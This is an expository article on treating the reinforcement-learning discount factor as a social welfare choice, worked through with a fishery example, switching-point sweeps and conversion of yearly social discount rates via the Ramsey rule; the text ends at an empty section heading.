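# Choosing the discount factor in reinforcement learning as a social welfare decision

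## What the discount factor does, and when setting it is a welfare decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward is a number that the designer assigns to an outcome. An action today can change rewards years later, so the designer must also decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers usually do this with the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%.

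Designers mostly pick γ by trying several values and keeping the one that trains best. For an agent that plays a video game, the choice affects little else. An agent that manages a reservoir or a forest spreads gains and losses over many people and several decades, so γ also determines how much the later people count. Economists have argued for generations about how much they should count, a question they call social discounting.

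### The decision model, with a fishery

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning is the search for the best policy.

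Suppose an agent sets the catch once a year for a hypothetical fishery that is either stocked or depleted. While the fishery is stocked, the agent can deplete it, which yields a benefit of 100 million that year and 2 million in every later year, or conserve it, which yields 5 million a year forever. This is a continuing task, meaning it has no natural end, so the totals cover an unlimited number of years.

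The discounted return of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value V of a state is the discounted return that the best policy can expect from there. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the values of different states together:

V(state) = the largest, over all actions, of [ reward now + γ × expected V(next state) ]

A depleted fishery yields 2 million a year whatever happens, so its value is 2/(1−γ). Depleting a stocked one is therefore worth 100 + 2γ/(1−γ), and conserving it forever is worth 5/(1−γ). The two are equal when

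100 + 2γ/(1−γ) = 5/(1−γ)

Multiplying through by 1−γ gives 100 − 98γ = 5, so γ = 95/98, or about 0.969. The best policy empties the fishery if γ is below this value and conserves it if γ is above. Waiting a few years before depleting it does not help, because a year's delay increases the discounted return only if γ is above 95/98, and then never depleting is better still.

A yearly discount rate r corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/(1+r), so the switching point is a rate of 3/95, or about 3.16%. Depletion brings in an extra 95 million at once and costs 3 million in every year after, and at this rate the immediate gain equals the present value of the later losses.

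### How far ahead a given factor reaches

γ is easier to interpret when converted to an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a constant reward received forever with discounting is worth as much as the same reward received for that many steps without discounting. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps it takes for a reward's weight to fall to one half.

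| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Value of depleting (millions) | Value of conserving (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | 118 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 298 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 2,098 | 5,000 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but it takes 459 steps to take in 99% of the value of a steady stream. The same small increase in γ also lengthens the horizon proportionally more when γ is closer to 1. Going from 0.900 to 0.901 lengthens it by about 1%, while going from 0.990 to 0.991 lengthens it by 11%. These horizons are measured in steps, so their length in time depends on how often the agent decides. If it decides once a day, a γ of 0.999 has a half-life of less than two years.

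At the fishery's switching point, the effective horizon is 98/3, or just under 33 years. Without discounting, conservation would take the same number of annual payments to catch up with depletion.

### Three jobs for one number

In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Each reading calls for a different kind of evidence.

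When γ is treated as an interest rate, it expresses a preference about time. A yearly factor of 0.95 means that a benefit in fifty years counts for about 8% of the same benefit today, purely because it comes later. No measurement of fish stocks could show this preference to be right or wrong. The fishery's returns are in money, and a discount factor for money reflects more than a discount factor for welfare does. The Ramsey rule, which is part of converting yearly rates, separates the two.

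If γ is read as a survival probability, it is an estimate, and one can work out what it should be. Suppose the process ends with probability 1−γ at every step, whatever the agent does. The expected undiscounted total of rewards up to the end then equals the expected discounted total over an infinite future. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes discounting as a softened deadline that can fall at any step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Those figures imply a γ of about 0.999998 per hour, or 0.982 per year. An agent with that discount factor would conserve the fishery.

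Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out a limit of the survival reading. Because γ is the same in every state and for every action, it misdescribes any process whose end depends on what the agent does. If heavy fishing makes a fishery more likely to collapse, for example, the model should include collapse as a state whose probability depends on the agent's actions, because a uniform γ would hide that risk.

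The remaining use of discounting is mathematical. Without it, the rewards from both fishery policies add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to compare them. Any γ below 1 makes the totals finite as long as the rewards are bounded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the second standard reason for discounting, which is that it makes the Bellman equation a contraction. Applying the equation to two different guesses at the values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single answer from any starting point. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that discounting can also make learning less noisy, though it introduces some bias. They call γ "artificial" when it serves only such purposes and "inherent" when it describes something in the problem itself, such as a time preference or a chance of shutdown.

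The need to keep the discounted sum finite gives almost no guidance for choosing γ, since 0.5 and 0.9999 both satisfy it. *Economic Model Predictive Control* calls this rationale for discounting unsatisfactory because it gives no insight into what the factor means. Learning stability does favour some values over others, but which ones depends on the algorithm and the data, not on anything about fish or people.

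Using one discount factor for several of these purposes causes problems when nobody keeps track of them. Suppose the fishery has the same yearly survival chance as the process above, 0.982, and its managers also want to discount later benefits at 2% a year. With either reason alone, the best policy is to conserve the stock. But the two factors multiply to about 0.963, which is below the switching point, so the agent depletes the stock. If the managers then defend that outcome by pointing to the risk of closure, they leave out their choice to discount later benefits, which was also needed to produce it.

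### A preference or a setting

Economists and engineers use the same discounting formula but mean different things by it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the difference to two cultures, one that tries to understand how people decide and one that tries to build controllers that act well. Economists treat the discount factor γ as a basic part of a person's preferences, which describes how willing that person is to trade present for future consumption. Koopmans supported this view in 1960 by showing that if preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates, and if people prefer good things sooner, then they discount exponentially with a single factor below 1. Economists also study departures from exponential discounting, such as giving extra weight to immediate payoffs. In reinforcement learning, Rawat writes, γ is often a tuning parameter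 that the user chooses.

Engineering papers support this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses a default discount factor of 0.99, and its reasons for changing it are that higher values plan further ahead but learn less stably. *XQCfD* (2026), which proposes a faster training algorithm, calculates γ from an effective horizon of one-fifth of the training episode's length and keeps it between 0.95 and 0.995. A thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), argues that ideally "the discount factors should come from the task itself", but notes that lower factors train more stably even when the objective has no discounting, and that this has made it unclear what the discount factor represents.

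Such rules are fine when the aim is to win a game or lift an object, because γ is only a means to that end and one can check afterwards whether the agent succeeds. In the fishery, however, the episode-length formula determines whether depletion or conservation scores higher. A simulation that runs for 100 yearly steps gets γ = 0.95, and depletion scores 138 million against 100 million for conservation. A simulation of 200 years gets γ = 0.975, and conservation scores 200 million against 178 million for depletion. The programmer who chose the length of the simulation has therefore also chosen whether to conserve the stock, very likely without noticing.

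Economists read the discount factor as a person's time preference, which they can try to estimate from that person's choices. This reading does not fully fit a fishery agent either, because the agent has no time preference until a designer gives it one. So when an agent acts on behalf of others, somebody has to choose γ rather than measure it, and needs a reason for the choice.

### Why a single fixed factor is a further assumption

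In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) tests how far rationality alone can justify a choice of discount factor. The paper states seven axioms for rational choice over time and derives the form of discounting they allow.

The axioms concern preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from it. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, which make it possible to put preferences under uncertainty on a numerical scale. Another requires indifference between policies that would produce exactly the same process. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive. The last axiom, horizon continuity, makes the very distant future matter less and less: following a policy for longer and longer before switching to some other one must bring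 the utility ever closer to that of never switching. From these Pitis obtains

utility = R(state, action) + Γ(state, action) × expected utility from the next state

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ can vary by state and action. It can exceed 1 in places, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run. Earlier derivations capped it at 1 by requiring a bounded utility for every conceivable sequence of events. Pitis objects that some of these sequences can never occur, and that a chess program doesn't have to evaluate the same pawn move repeated forever.

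A small example shows preferences that a fixed γ cannot express. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Leaving the middle path at once is worth 80, and leaving it after one more step is worth 70. Leaving the high path at once is worth 70, and leaving it after one more step is worth 60. These preferences don't look irrational, and they satisfy the axioms. But fitting rewards to them with γ = 0.9, treating the three paths as the states, gives −30 for staying on the high path forever and −20 for staying on the middle path. This reverses the original order, and the same reversal occurs for every γ from 0 up to 1.

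So a constant discount factor is an assumption beyond rationality. Every fixed γ below 1 also satisfies all seven axioms, so an agent that depletes the fishery at γ = 0.9 and one that conserves it at γ = 0.99 are equally rational by this standard.

A defender of fixed discounting can reply that the rewards can be adjusted to suit the discount factor. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is exactly one set of rewards under which the fixed-γ model has the right best policy and assigns it the right utility. Suppose the managers judge the fishery at 0.99 but want to run the agent at 0.9. They can enter 50 for a year of conservation (in place of 5), 118 for the year of depletion (in place of 100) and 20 for each depleted year (in place of 2). The agent then conserves, and values the two options at 500 and 298, as it would with the original rewards and a γ of 0.99. The theorem covers only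 the best policy, and the model may still rank the inferior ones in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never finds the best. The new rewards also no longer measure what anyone gets out of the fishery in a given year, so a designer can make any γ harmless this way only if the rewards don't have to record real benefits.

### When the choice is a welfare decision

Setting γ is a welfare decision when the rewards stand for benefits to people, the effects of an action fall at different times, and the best policy depends on γ. If any of these conditions fails, the choice is technical, and tuning is a reasonable way to make it.

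Many rewards do not represent benefits. If a robot's rewards for reaching a goal are added up without discounting, it earns no more for arriving sooner. Discounting penalises each wasted step, so a designer may use it only to make the robot hurry, and no future person loses anything. By contrast, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies one agent acting for several people, motivated partly by resource allocation and climate policy. It defines social welfare as the sum of everyone's discounted payoffs, so the discount factors are part of what "better for these people" means. Changing one can change which policy counts as better, even when every payoff stays the same.

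The condition about timing excludes a large class of deployed systems. Many recommender systems treat each visitor as a separate problem, assuming that today's suggestion has no effect on who turns up tomorrow. As long as that assumption holds, each decision can maximise its own immediate reward, and γ is irrelevant. But if the suggestions change people's tastes over the years, the assumption is false and the choice of γ matters again.

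We can calculate whether the best policy depends on γ. Kaelbling and colleagues give a case with three possible first actions. At γ = 0.9 these are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best, and the third has the highest long-run average reward. They conclude that the criterion needs to be chosen carefully in any application. In other problems, γ makes no difference. If depleting the fishery brought in only 4 million in the first year, conservation would bring in more every year and would be the better policy at every γ.

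Even when all three conditions hold, a discounted sum is only one way to combine welfare over time. A planner might instead judge a policy by its worst period, or multiply the periods' welfare together. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), on controllers that serve a social goal, lists this choice among its open challenges. It says that infinite-horizon problems may call for discounting, but that the properties of discounting still need study. Most designers will still start from the discounted sum, because the standard learning methods assume it. For them, the practical question is whether the values of γ they would seriously consider fall on both sides of a switching point. Fishery managers choosing between 0.98 and 0.999 don't have to settle on one, since the agent conserves at either value. If they are choosing between 0.95 and 0.98, the agent's behavior depends on the choice, so they have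 to decide how much the people who will fish there in forty years should count.

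## Testing whether the choice changes the best policy

A designer can test whether the disputed discount factors fall on both sides of a switching point by solving the problem at many values of γ and marking where the best policy changes. The designer can then place the discount rates that the parties actually defend on the same scale. If the best policy stays the same from the lowest of these rates to the highest, the parties can make this decision without settling which rate is right.

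The result depends on the numbers in the model. If depleting the fishery brought in 60 million in the first year instead of 100 million, the switching point would rise from a yearly rate of 3.16% to 5.45%, and a manager who favours 5% would switch from depleting the stock to conserving it. When a figure like this is uncertain, the designer should repeat the sweep at both ends of its plausible range.

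Sometimes γ hardly matters. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) trained agents on a small teaching problem with ten random seeds per setting. Agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 both reached the best possible return, although their effective horizons are 2 and 20 steps. Only the agents with γ = 0 failed to reach it.

A sweep over γ should record what the agent does as well as how it scores. Discounted returns at different values of γ are not comparable, because a higher γ gives a larger total for the same positive yearly rewards. It helps to record the action in each state, how far the best policy leads the runner-up, and the consequences in ordinary units such as tonnes of fish per year. *Learning to Explore* (2026) reports the scores of the language-model agents trained in the study and the average number of steps they took, which rose with γ in every environment.

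### Why there are finitely many switching points

A sweep over γ can work only if the best policy changes at finitely many values. This is true when there are finitely many states and actions, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, its values satisfy the Bellman equation without the maximum over actions. This gives one linear equation per state, with γ in the coefficients. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants that are polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. It is zero only where its numerator is zero, and a polynomial has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. So in each state, two policies tie either at every γ or at finitely many values, and their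 ranking can change only at a tie. Since there are finitely many such policies, there are finitely many switching points.

In the fishery, the value of conserving minus the value of depleting is (98γ − 95)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at 95/98.

Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state the result as a division of the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, with the set of best policies staying the same within each. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an upper limit on the number of different sets. For the fishery, the limit is five and the actual number is three (deplete, a tie, conserve). The limit grows with the number of pairs of policies, so it helps little in large problems.

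Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an exact alternative to testing separate values of γ. It is a version of the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, that works through the whole range of γ and returns the intervals on which one policy stays best. They knew of no guarantee on its running time and no public implementation, so most designers will have to test a grid of values.

The argument does not cover problems with infinitely many states or actions. If the agent can set the catch at any tonnage, the best catch may shift slightly with every change in γ, so the designer has to check how far it moves across the disputed range. *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2019) derives results on how optimal decisions respond to the discount factor, with applications including investment and pricing.

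### Why testing two endpoints is not enough

In the fishery, raising γ always helps conservation, so comparing the lowest and highest disputed rates would be enough. It is not enough in general. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three possible first actions, after which everything follows automatically. Action 1 pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Action 2 pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8. Action 3 also pays nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their values are

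- action 1: 1
- action 2: 6γ − 8γ²
- action 3: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Actions 1 and 2 tie when 8γ² − 6γ + 1 = (4γ − 1)(2γ − 1) = 0, so the ties are at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. The value of action 3 is 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)², which has its maximum of 1 at γ = 3/4.

| γ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | Action 1 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | Action 2 |
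| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | Action 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Actions 1 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | Action 1 |

Action 1 is best below 1/4, action 2 between 1/4 and 1/2, and action 1 again above 1/2. A very impatient agent ignores both the gain and the loss from action 2, while a patient one counts the loss almost in full. Only an agent in between values the gain enough to choose action 2 and discounts the later loss enough not to be deterred by it. The set of best policies stays the same above the tie at 3/4, so 3/4 is this problem's Blackwell discount factor. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a similar case, a choice between 10 now and a gain of 50 followed by a loss of 50. The second option is better only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

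The same thing can happen at realistic social discount rates. Suppose a seabed mine costs 100 million to open, earns 10 million a year for 30 years and costs 220 million to clean up in year 31. Its present value is −3.5 million at a yearly rate of 1%, +8.0 million at 3% and −2.9 million at 7%. The mine is worth opening only at rates between about 1.3% and 6.4%, so someone who tested only 1% and 7% would wrongly conclude that the rate didn't matter.

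Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that such reversals can occur at any even number of discount factors, placed anywhere between 0 and 1. For any such set of points, there is a problem with just two actions in which two policies alternate as the only best policy, switching at exactly those points (Theorem 3.7). In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while the other leads through a chain of rewards whose discounted sum is a polynomial in γ. They choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at each chosen point. Because the number of crossings is even, the same policy is best near 0 and near 1, even though the best policy changes in between.

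Descartes' rule of signs gives a quick check on whether a problem could behave like this. Two policies can't have more switching points than the number of times the sign changes in the step-by-step differences between their expected rewards. Depleting the fishery instead of conserving it gains 95 million and then loses 3 million every year, so the sign changes once. For the mine, the sign changes twice, from the opening cost to the earnings and from the earnings to the clean-up cost.

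Comparing learned policies at two values of the discount factor γ can still show that the choice matters. In *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025) train an agent to steer a toy economy towards meeting basic needs within environmental limits. They show the policies it learns at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, and say that the discount factor plays a key role because the path to the goal is long. But if those two policies had been similar, the policy at γ = 0.65 could still have been different.

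### Choosing the values to test

Values spaced evenly in γ make a poor grid. Five of them from 0.9 to 0.999 have effective horizons of 10, 13, 20, 39 and 1,000 steps, which leaves a huge gap at the patient end. It is better to space them evenly in log(1−γ), because each value then lengthens the horizon by the same proportion. Five values chosen this way are 0.9, 0.968, 0.990, 0.997 and 0.999, with horizons of roughly 10, 32, 100, 316 and 1,000 steps. *Never Give Up* (2020), which trains a family of policies with different discount factors, uses this formula for N values numbered from i = 0 to N−1:

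γᵢ = 1 − exp( [ (N−1−i) log(1−γ_max) + i log(1−γ_min) ] / (N−1) )

With yearly steps, 1−γ is nearly equal to the yearly discount rate, so testing rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% is almost the same as testing those values of 1−γ. The grid should also include the rates that people defend. When two neighbouring values give different best policies, the designer can test a value between them and repeat until the switching point is known precisely enough.

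When two neighbouring discount factors on the grid give the same best policy, a different policy could still be best somewhere between them. Feinberg and He give a bound that can sometimes rule this out. Let k be the ratio of the longer effective horizon to the shorter. Between the two discount factors, a policy's value in any state changes by at most k − 1 times the largest magnitude of its value across all states. On a grid that is even in log(1−γ), k is the same for every pair of neighbours. In the fishery at γ = 0.99, conserving has a value of 500 million, against 298 million for the alternative, and the bound guarantees that conserving stays ahead from about γ = 0.9875 to 0.992. The best policy actually switches much further away, at 0.969, so the bound is safe but requires a fine grid. A check that takes less computation is to take each policy the sweep found and calculate its value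 across the whole range.

### Learning noise, near-ties and failed training

All of this assumes the designer can find the best policy at each γ. A trained agent's policy only approximates the best one, so two agents trained at different values of γ may behave differently for reasons unrelated to discounting.

Some of the disagreement between agents trained at different values of γ is noise from training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's preferred action changes during training. In a typical run of DQN, a widely used algorithm, on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The figure was still about 5% late in training, when scores had stopped improving. So agents trained at 0.98 and 0.99 are likely to disagree in many states even if the same policy is best at both. To measure this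 noise, a designer can train several agents at each γ with different random seeds and check how often agents with the same γ disagree. Disagreement between two values of γ is informative only if it is clearly larger than disagreement within each value.

Noise matters more when actions are nearly tied, because a small error can put the wrong one first. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, action 3 is within 1% of action 1 for every γ from 0.675 to 0.825. An agent with errors of that size could choose either, so a sweep could show switches that don't exist. Test scores can be noisy too. *Back to the Definition* (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated shopping site and reports scores of 76.3, 79.2, 78.1, 80.5 and 81.0 as γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99. The paper concludes that larger discount factors work better, which fits the overall trend, but the dip at 0.95 is small enough to be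 chance. Two actions with nearly equal values can still have very different outcomes for the people affected, so the designer should report near-ties to whoever makes the decision.

Training can also fail at some values of γ and not at others. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that three different algorithms earned about the same reward as a random policy at γ = 0.99 but improved substantially at a lower γ. In a simplified model of the task, the learning signal for an action is (1−γ) times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so at γ = 0.99 the signal is a hundredth of its size at γ = 0. According to the paper, actual updates may shrink less because other parts of the algorithms also affect them.

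In the fishery, a failure like this could be mistaken for a preference for depletion at high γ. The designer can detect it by scoring all the trained policies at the same γ. If the agent trained at 0.99 depletes the stock and the one trained at 0.98 conserves it, then at γ = 0.99 the depleting policy scores 298 million and the conserving policy scores 500 million. This would show that the agent trained at 0.99 failed to find the best policy for its own discount factor.

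Other settings have to stay fixed during the sweep. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on maze tasks with eight seeds each, but its method ties a second parameter to γ. The paper points out that its sweep therefore changes both, so the results can't isolate the effect of discounting.

In one of the more careful recent sweeps, Samiei and colleagues trained an agent to collect 40 rewards placed in two clusters on a grid. They used a table-based algorithm with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, each roughly doubling the effective horizon of the last, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They also varied how widely the rewards were scattered, on a scale from 1 to 10. The best discount factor was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) for scatter levels 1 to 5, and 0.969 (about 32 steps) for levels 6 to 10. This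 pattern held for different learning step sizes. The two values were adjacent in the sweep, so it locates the change only to within a factor of about two in horizon.

Samiei and colleagues judged every agent in the sweep mainly by its undiscounted total reward, so their results show which γ trains best for a fixed goal. No agent could score higher than one that truly maximised this total at γ = 1, so the peaks at 0.938 and 0.969 reflect the limits of the learning method. In a dispute about future people, however, γ is part of the goal, and the designer has to look at how the best policy changes with γ.

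## Converting a yearly social discount rate into a per-step discount factor

People who disagree about how much the future should count usually state their positions as yearly percentages, but a learning algorithm needs a discount factor per step. To convert one into the other, a designer has to know how long a step lasts, what the rewards measure and which risks the yearly rate already includes. A mistake about any of these can move the discount factor past a switching point and change the agent's policy, even when everyone agrees on how much the future should count.

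### The length of a step

If r is the yearly rate and Δt is the length of a step in years, then

γ = (1+r)^(−Δt)

A year contains 1/Δt steps, and multiplying γ by itself that many times has to give the yearly factor 1/(1+r). Solving for r gives the yearly rate behind an existing agent's factor:

r = γ^(−1/Δt) − 1

| Step length | γ needed for 3.5% a year | Yearly rate if γ = 0.99 | Yearly rate if γ = 0.999 |
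|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.8420 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 0.9662 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 month | 0.99714 | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 week | 0.99934 | 69% | 5.3% |
| 1 day | 0.99991 | 3,800% | 44% |
| 1 hour | 0.999996 | over 10⁴⁰% | 640,000% |

A γ of 0.99 can therefore imply mild or very steep discounting, depending on the length of a time step. With yearly steps, it implies a lower discount rate than most governments use. With daily steps, a benefit one year away keeps less than 3% of its weight.

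Suppose the fishery's managers first build a model with yearly steps and γ = 0.99, in which conserving is worth 500 million. They then switch to daily steps so that the agent can react to the weather, and divide the 5 million a year into about 13,700 a day, but keep γ at 0.99. Conserving is now worth about 1.4 million, so the agent takes the 100 million. With the converted factor, 0.99^(1/365) or about 0.999972, conserving is worth roughly 498 million. The remaining difference of 2 million arises because the money now comes in throughout the year instead of all at its start.

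Rounding γ matters more when steps are short. The daily factor for a yearly rate of 3.5% is about 0.9999058. Rounding it to 0.99991 changes the yearly rate to 3.3%, and rounding it to 0.9999 changes the rate to 3.7%. It is safer to store the yearly rate and the step length and let the program compute γ.

Steps can also differ in length. If an agent inspects a forest after two years in some states and after ten in others, it needs a different discount factor for each interval. γ then depends on the state and action, as Pitis's axioms allow.

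### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate the yearly rate with the Ramsey rule. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, economists later derived the rule from Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of how much of its income a nation should save.

Take a society that adds up the welfare of each year and discounts it at a rate of pure time preference δ. Let c₀ be average consumption this year and c₁ average consumption next year. Someone gives up one pound of consumption now and receives 1+r pounds in a year. The exchange leaves total welfare unchanged if

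u′(c₀) = (1+r) × u′(c₁) / (1+δ)

where u′(c) is the welfare that one extra pound produces for a person who consumes c. Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−η). The number η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. At η = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and at η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, then c₁ = (1+g)c₀, and the condition becomes

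1 + r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η

For small rates this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

With δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, the approximate formula gives 3.5% and the exact one gives 3.53%. The rule discounts a future pound for two separate reasons. Later welfare may count for less, and later people may be richer, so the pound benefits them less.

Growth is a forecast, δ is a value judgment, and η is partly both, because researchers can estimate it from behaviour but it also expresses how much a society minds inequality. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range of η (which they write as μ) for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25. At that value, an extra pound for one person gets about 2.4 times the weight of an extra pound for someone with twice the income.

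Even this narrow range can change the best policy in the fishery. Suppose that δ and growth are both 1.5%. With η = 1, the rate is 3.0% and the best policy is to conserve. With η = 1.25, the rate is about 3.4%, which is above the switching point of 3.16%, so the best policy is to deplete. Two managers who agree about pure time preference could therefore still disagree about whether to conserve the fish.

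### Money rewards and welfare rewards

The yearly discount rate should be r = δ + ηg when rewards are measured in money and δ when they are measured in welfare. The fishery's rewards are in money, so with δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, r is 3.5% and the yearly discount factor should be 1/1.035, or about 0.966. At that factor, depleting the stock is worth 157 million and conserving it is worth 148 million, so the agent depletes it.

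Discounting money at δ is a mistake here because it ignores growth in consumption. Consumption that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and with η = 1 a pound then does half as much good. A designer who has read that δ is the ethically important number might still enter 1.5% directly. Conserving would then be worth 338 million and depleting 233 million, so the agent would keep the fish. Many people would prefer that outcome, but the calculation contradicts the designer's own assumptions. If the designer thinks depletion is unacceptable anyway, they can reconsider δ or the growth forecast, or check whether the rewards leave out something valuable about the fishery.

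It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and discount welfare at the government's 3.5%. Suppose the same figures (100, 2 and 5) recorded welfare, for instance years of healthy life that the catch supports. A healthy year does not automatically lose value because the person living it has a higher income, so the right rate would be δ, and the agent should conserve. At 3.5%, the agent would deplete, because that rate includes a growth effect that doesn't apply to healthy years. The Cato Institute article makes this mistake when it explains ηg. It says that if future people will be richer and we care about equity, "we should discount their well-being more", but ηg reduces the weight of their extra money, while only δ reduces the weight of their well-being.

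A designer can also convert each money reward into welfare by dividing the reward in year t by (1+g)^(ηt), and then discount with δ. This gives the same result as discounting the original money rewards at the exact Ramsey rate. Scaling the rewards for income and then discounting at r counts income growth twice. With the figures above, the combined rate would be about 5.6%.

British health policy shows how the two conventions can give nearly the same result. In its older guidance, the Treasury discounted most benefits at 3.5% but health at 1.5%, arguing that the 2% wealth effect was not relevant to health. Freeman and Groom call this approach "not strictly incorrect", but they recommend converting health into money in each period and then discounting at the standard rate. They find that the present value barely changes if the money value of health rises by 2% a year. At a standard rate of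 3.5%, a health benefit 30 years away keeps 64% of its weight under the old method and 65% under the new one.

Not everyone accepts that the same method works for both health and money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, one consultant points out that nobody can save or trade health like money, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health in old age. These points challenge the assumption of a positive time preference for health. But a designer whose agent has to compare hospital costs in pounds with benefits in healthy years still needs to express all the rewards in a common unit.

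A standard MDP gives the same reward for the same state and action whatever the date, so it can't directly represent rising relative prices. If every reward rises at the same yearly rate p, the designer can account for this by using a discount factor of (1+p)/(1+r) per year. If only some rewards rise, as when health benefits grow in value and equipment costs stay flat, no single γ can account for the change, and the designer has to add the year to the state so that the reward can depend on it.

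Freeman and Groom say that, as a default, the relative price of ecosystem services should rise at the rate of income growth. If all the fishery's yearly benefits were ecosystem services and their value grew by 2% a year, the 3 million a year lost through depletion would have a present value of about 204 million at a discount rate of 3.5%. That is far more than the 95 million gained immediately by depleting the fishery, so conserving it would be right even at a rate that otherwise favours depletion.

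The growth rate g in the rule should also describe the people who receive the rewards. If national income grows by 2% but incomes in the fishing villages stay flat, g is zero for the villages and r equals δ. If the villages get poorer, r is below δ. Freeman and Groom would instead keep one national rate, give more weight to benefits for poorer regions, and change the weights over time if the regions grow at different speeds. Either method can work in a simple fishery model, provided the designer doesn't use both.

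The Ramsey rule becomes unreliable for very large decisions because it takes growth as given, while an agent that sets taxes or emissions for a whole economy changes growth. Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard rate for projects this large. In an MDP, this means simulating what people consume, using the welfare from that consumption as the reward, and discounting by δ. With η = 1, the welfare function is the logarithm of consumption. Growth then affects the rewards directly, so an extra pound of consumption adds more reward in a future that the agent's policy has made poorer.

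Confusing money with welfare also makes some famous disagreements seem more about ethics than they are. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used an average rate of 1.4%, and the economist William Nordhaus used 5.5% in reply. According to the Cato Institute, δ was 0.1% for Stern and 1.5% for Nordhaus, so pure time preference accounted for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their rates, and ηg for the other 2.7. With rewards in money, Stern's rate would conserve the fishery and Nordhaus's would deplete it, but if the same figures measured welfare, either man's δ would conserve it.

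Inflation needs the same care as growth. Rewards in today's prices need a real rate, which excludes inflation, and rewards in future cash amounts need a nominal rate, which includes it. The York discussion compares the UK's new 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of about 5%, but an ordinary bond yield includes compensation for inflation and the 3% does not. Freeman and Groom list inflation-adjusted yields of 1.7% to 2.2% for government bonds of 10 to 40 years. Discounting the fishery's constant real payments at the nominal 5% would deplete it solely because the units don't match.

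### The chance that the process ends

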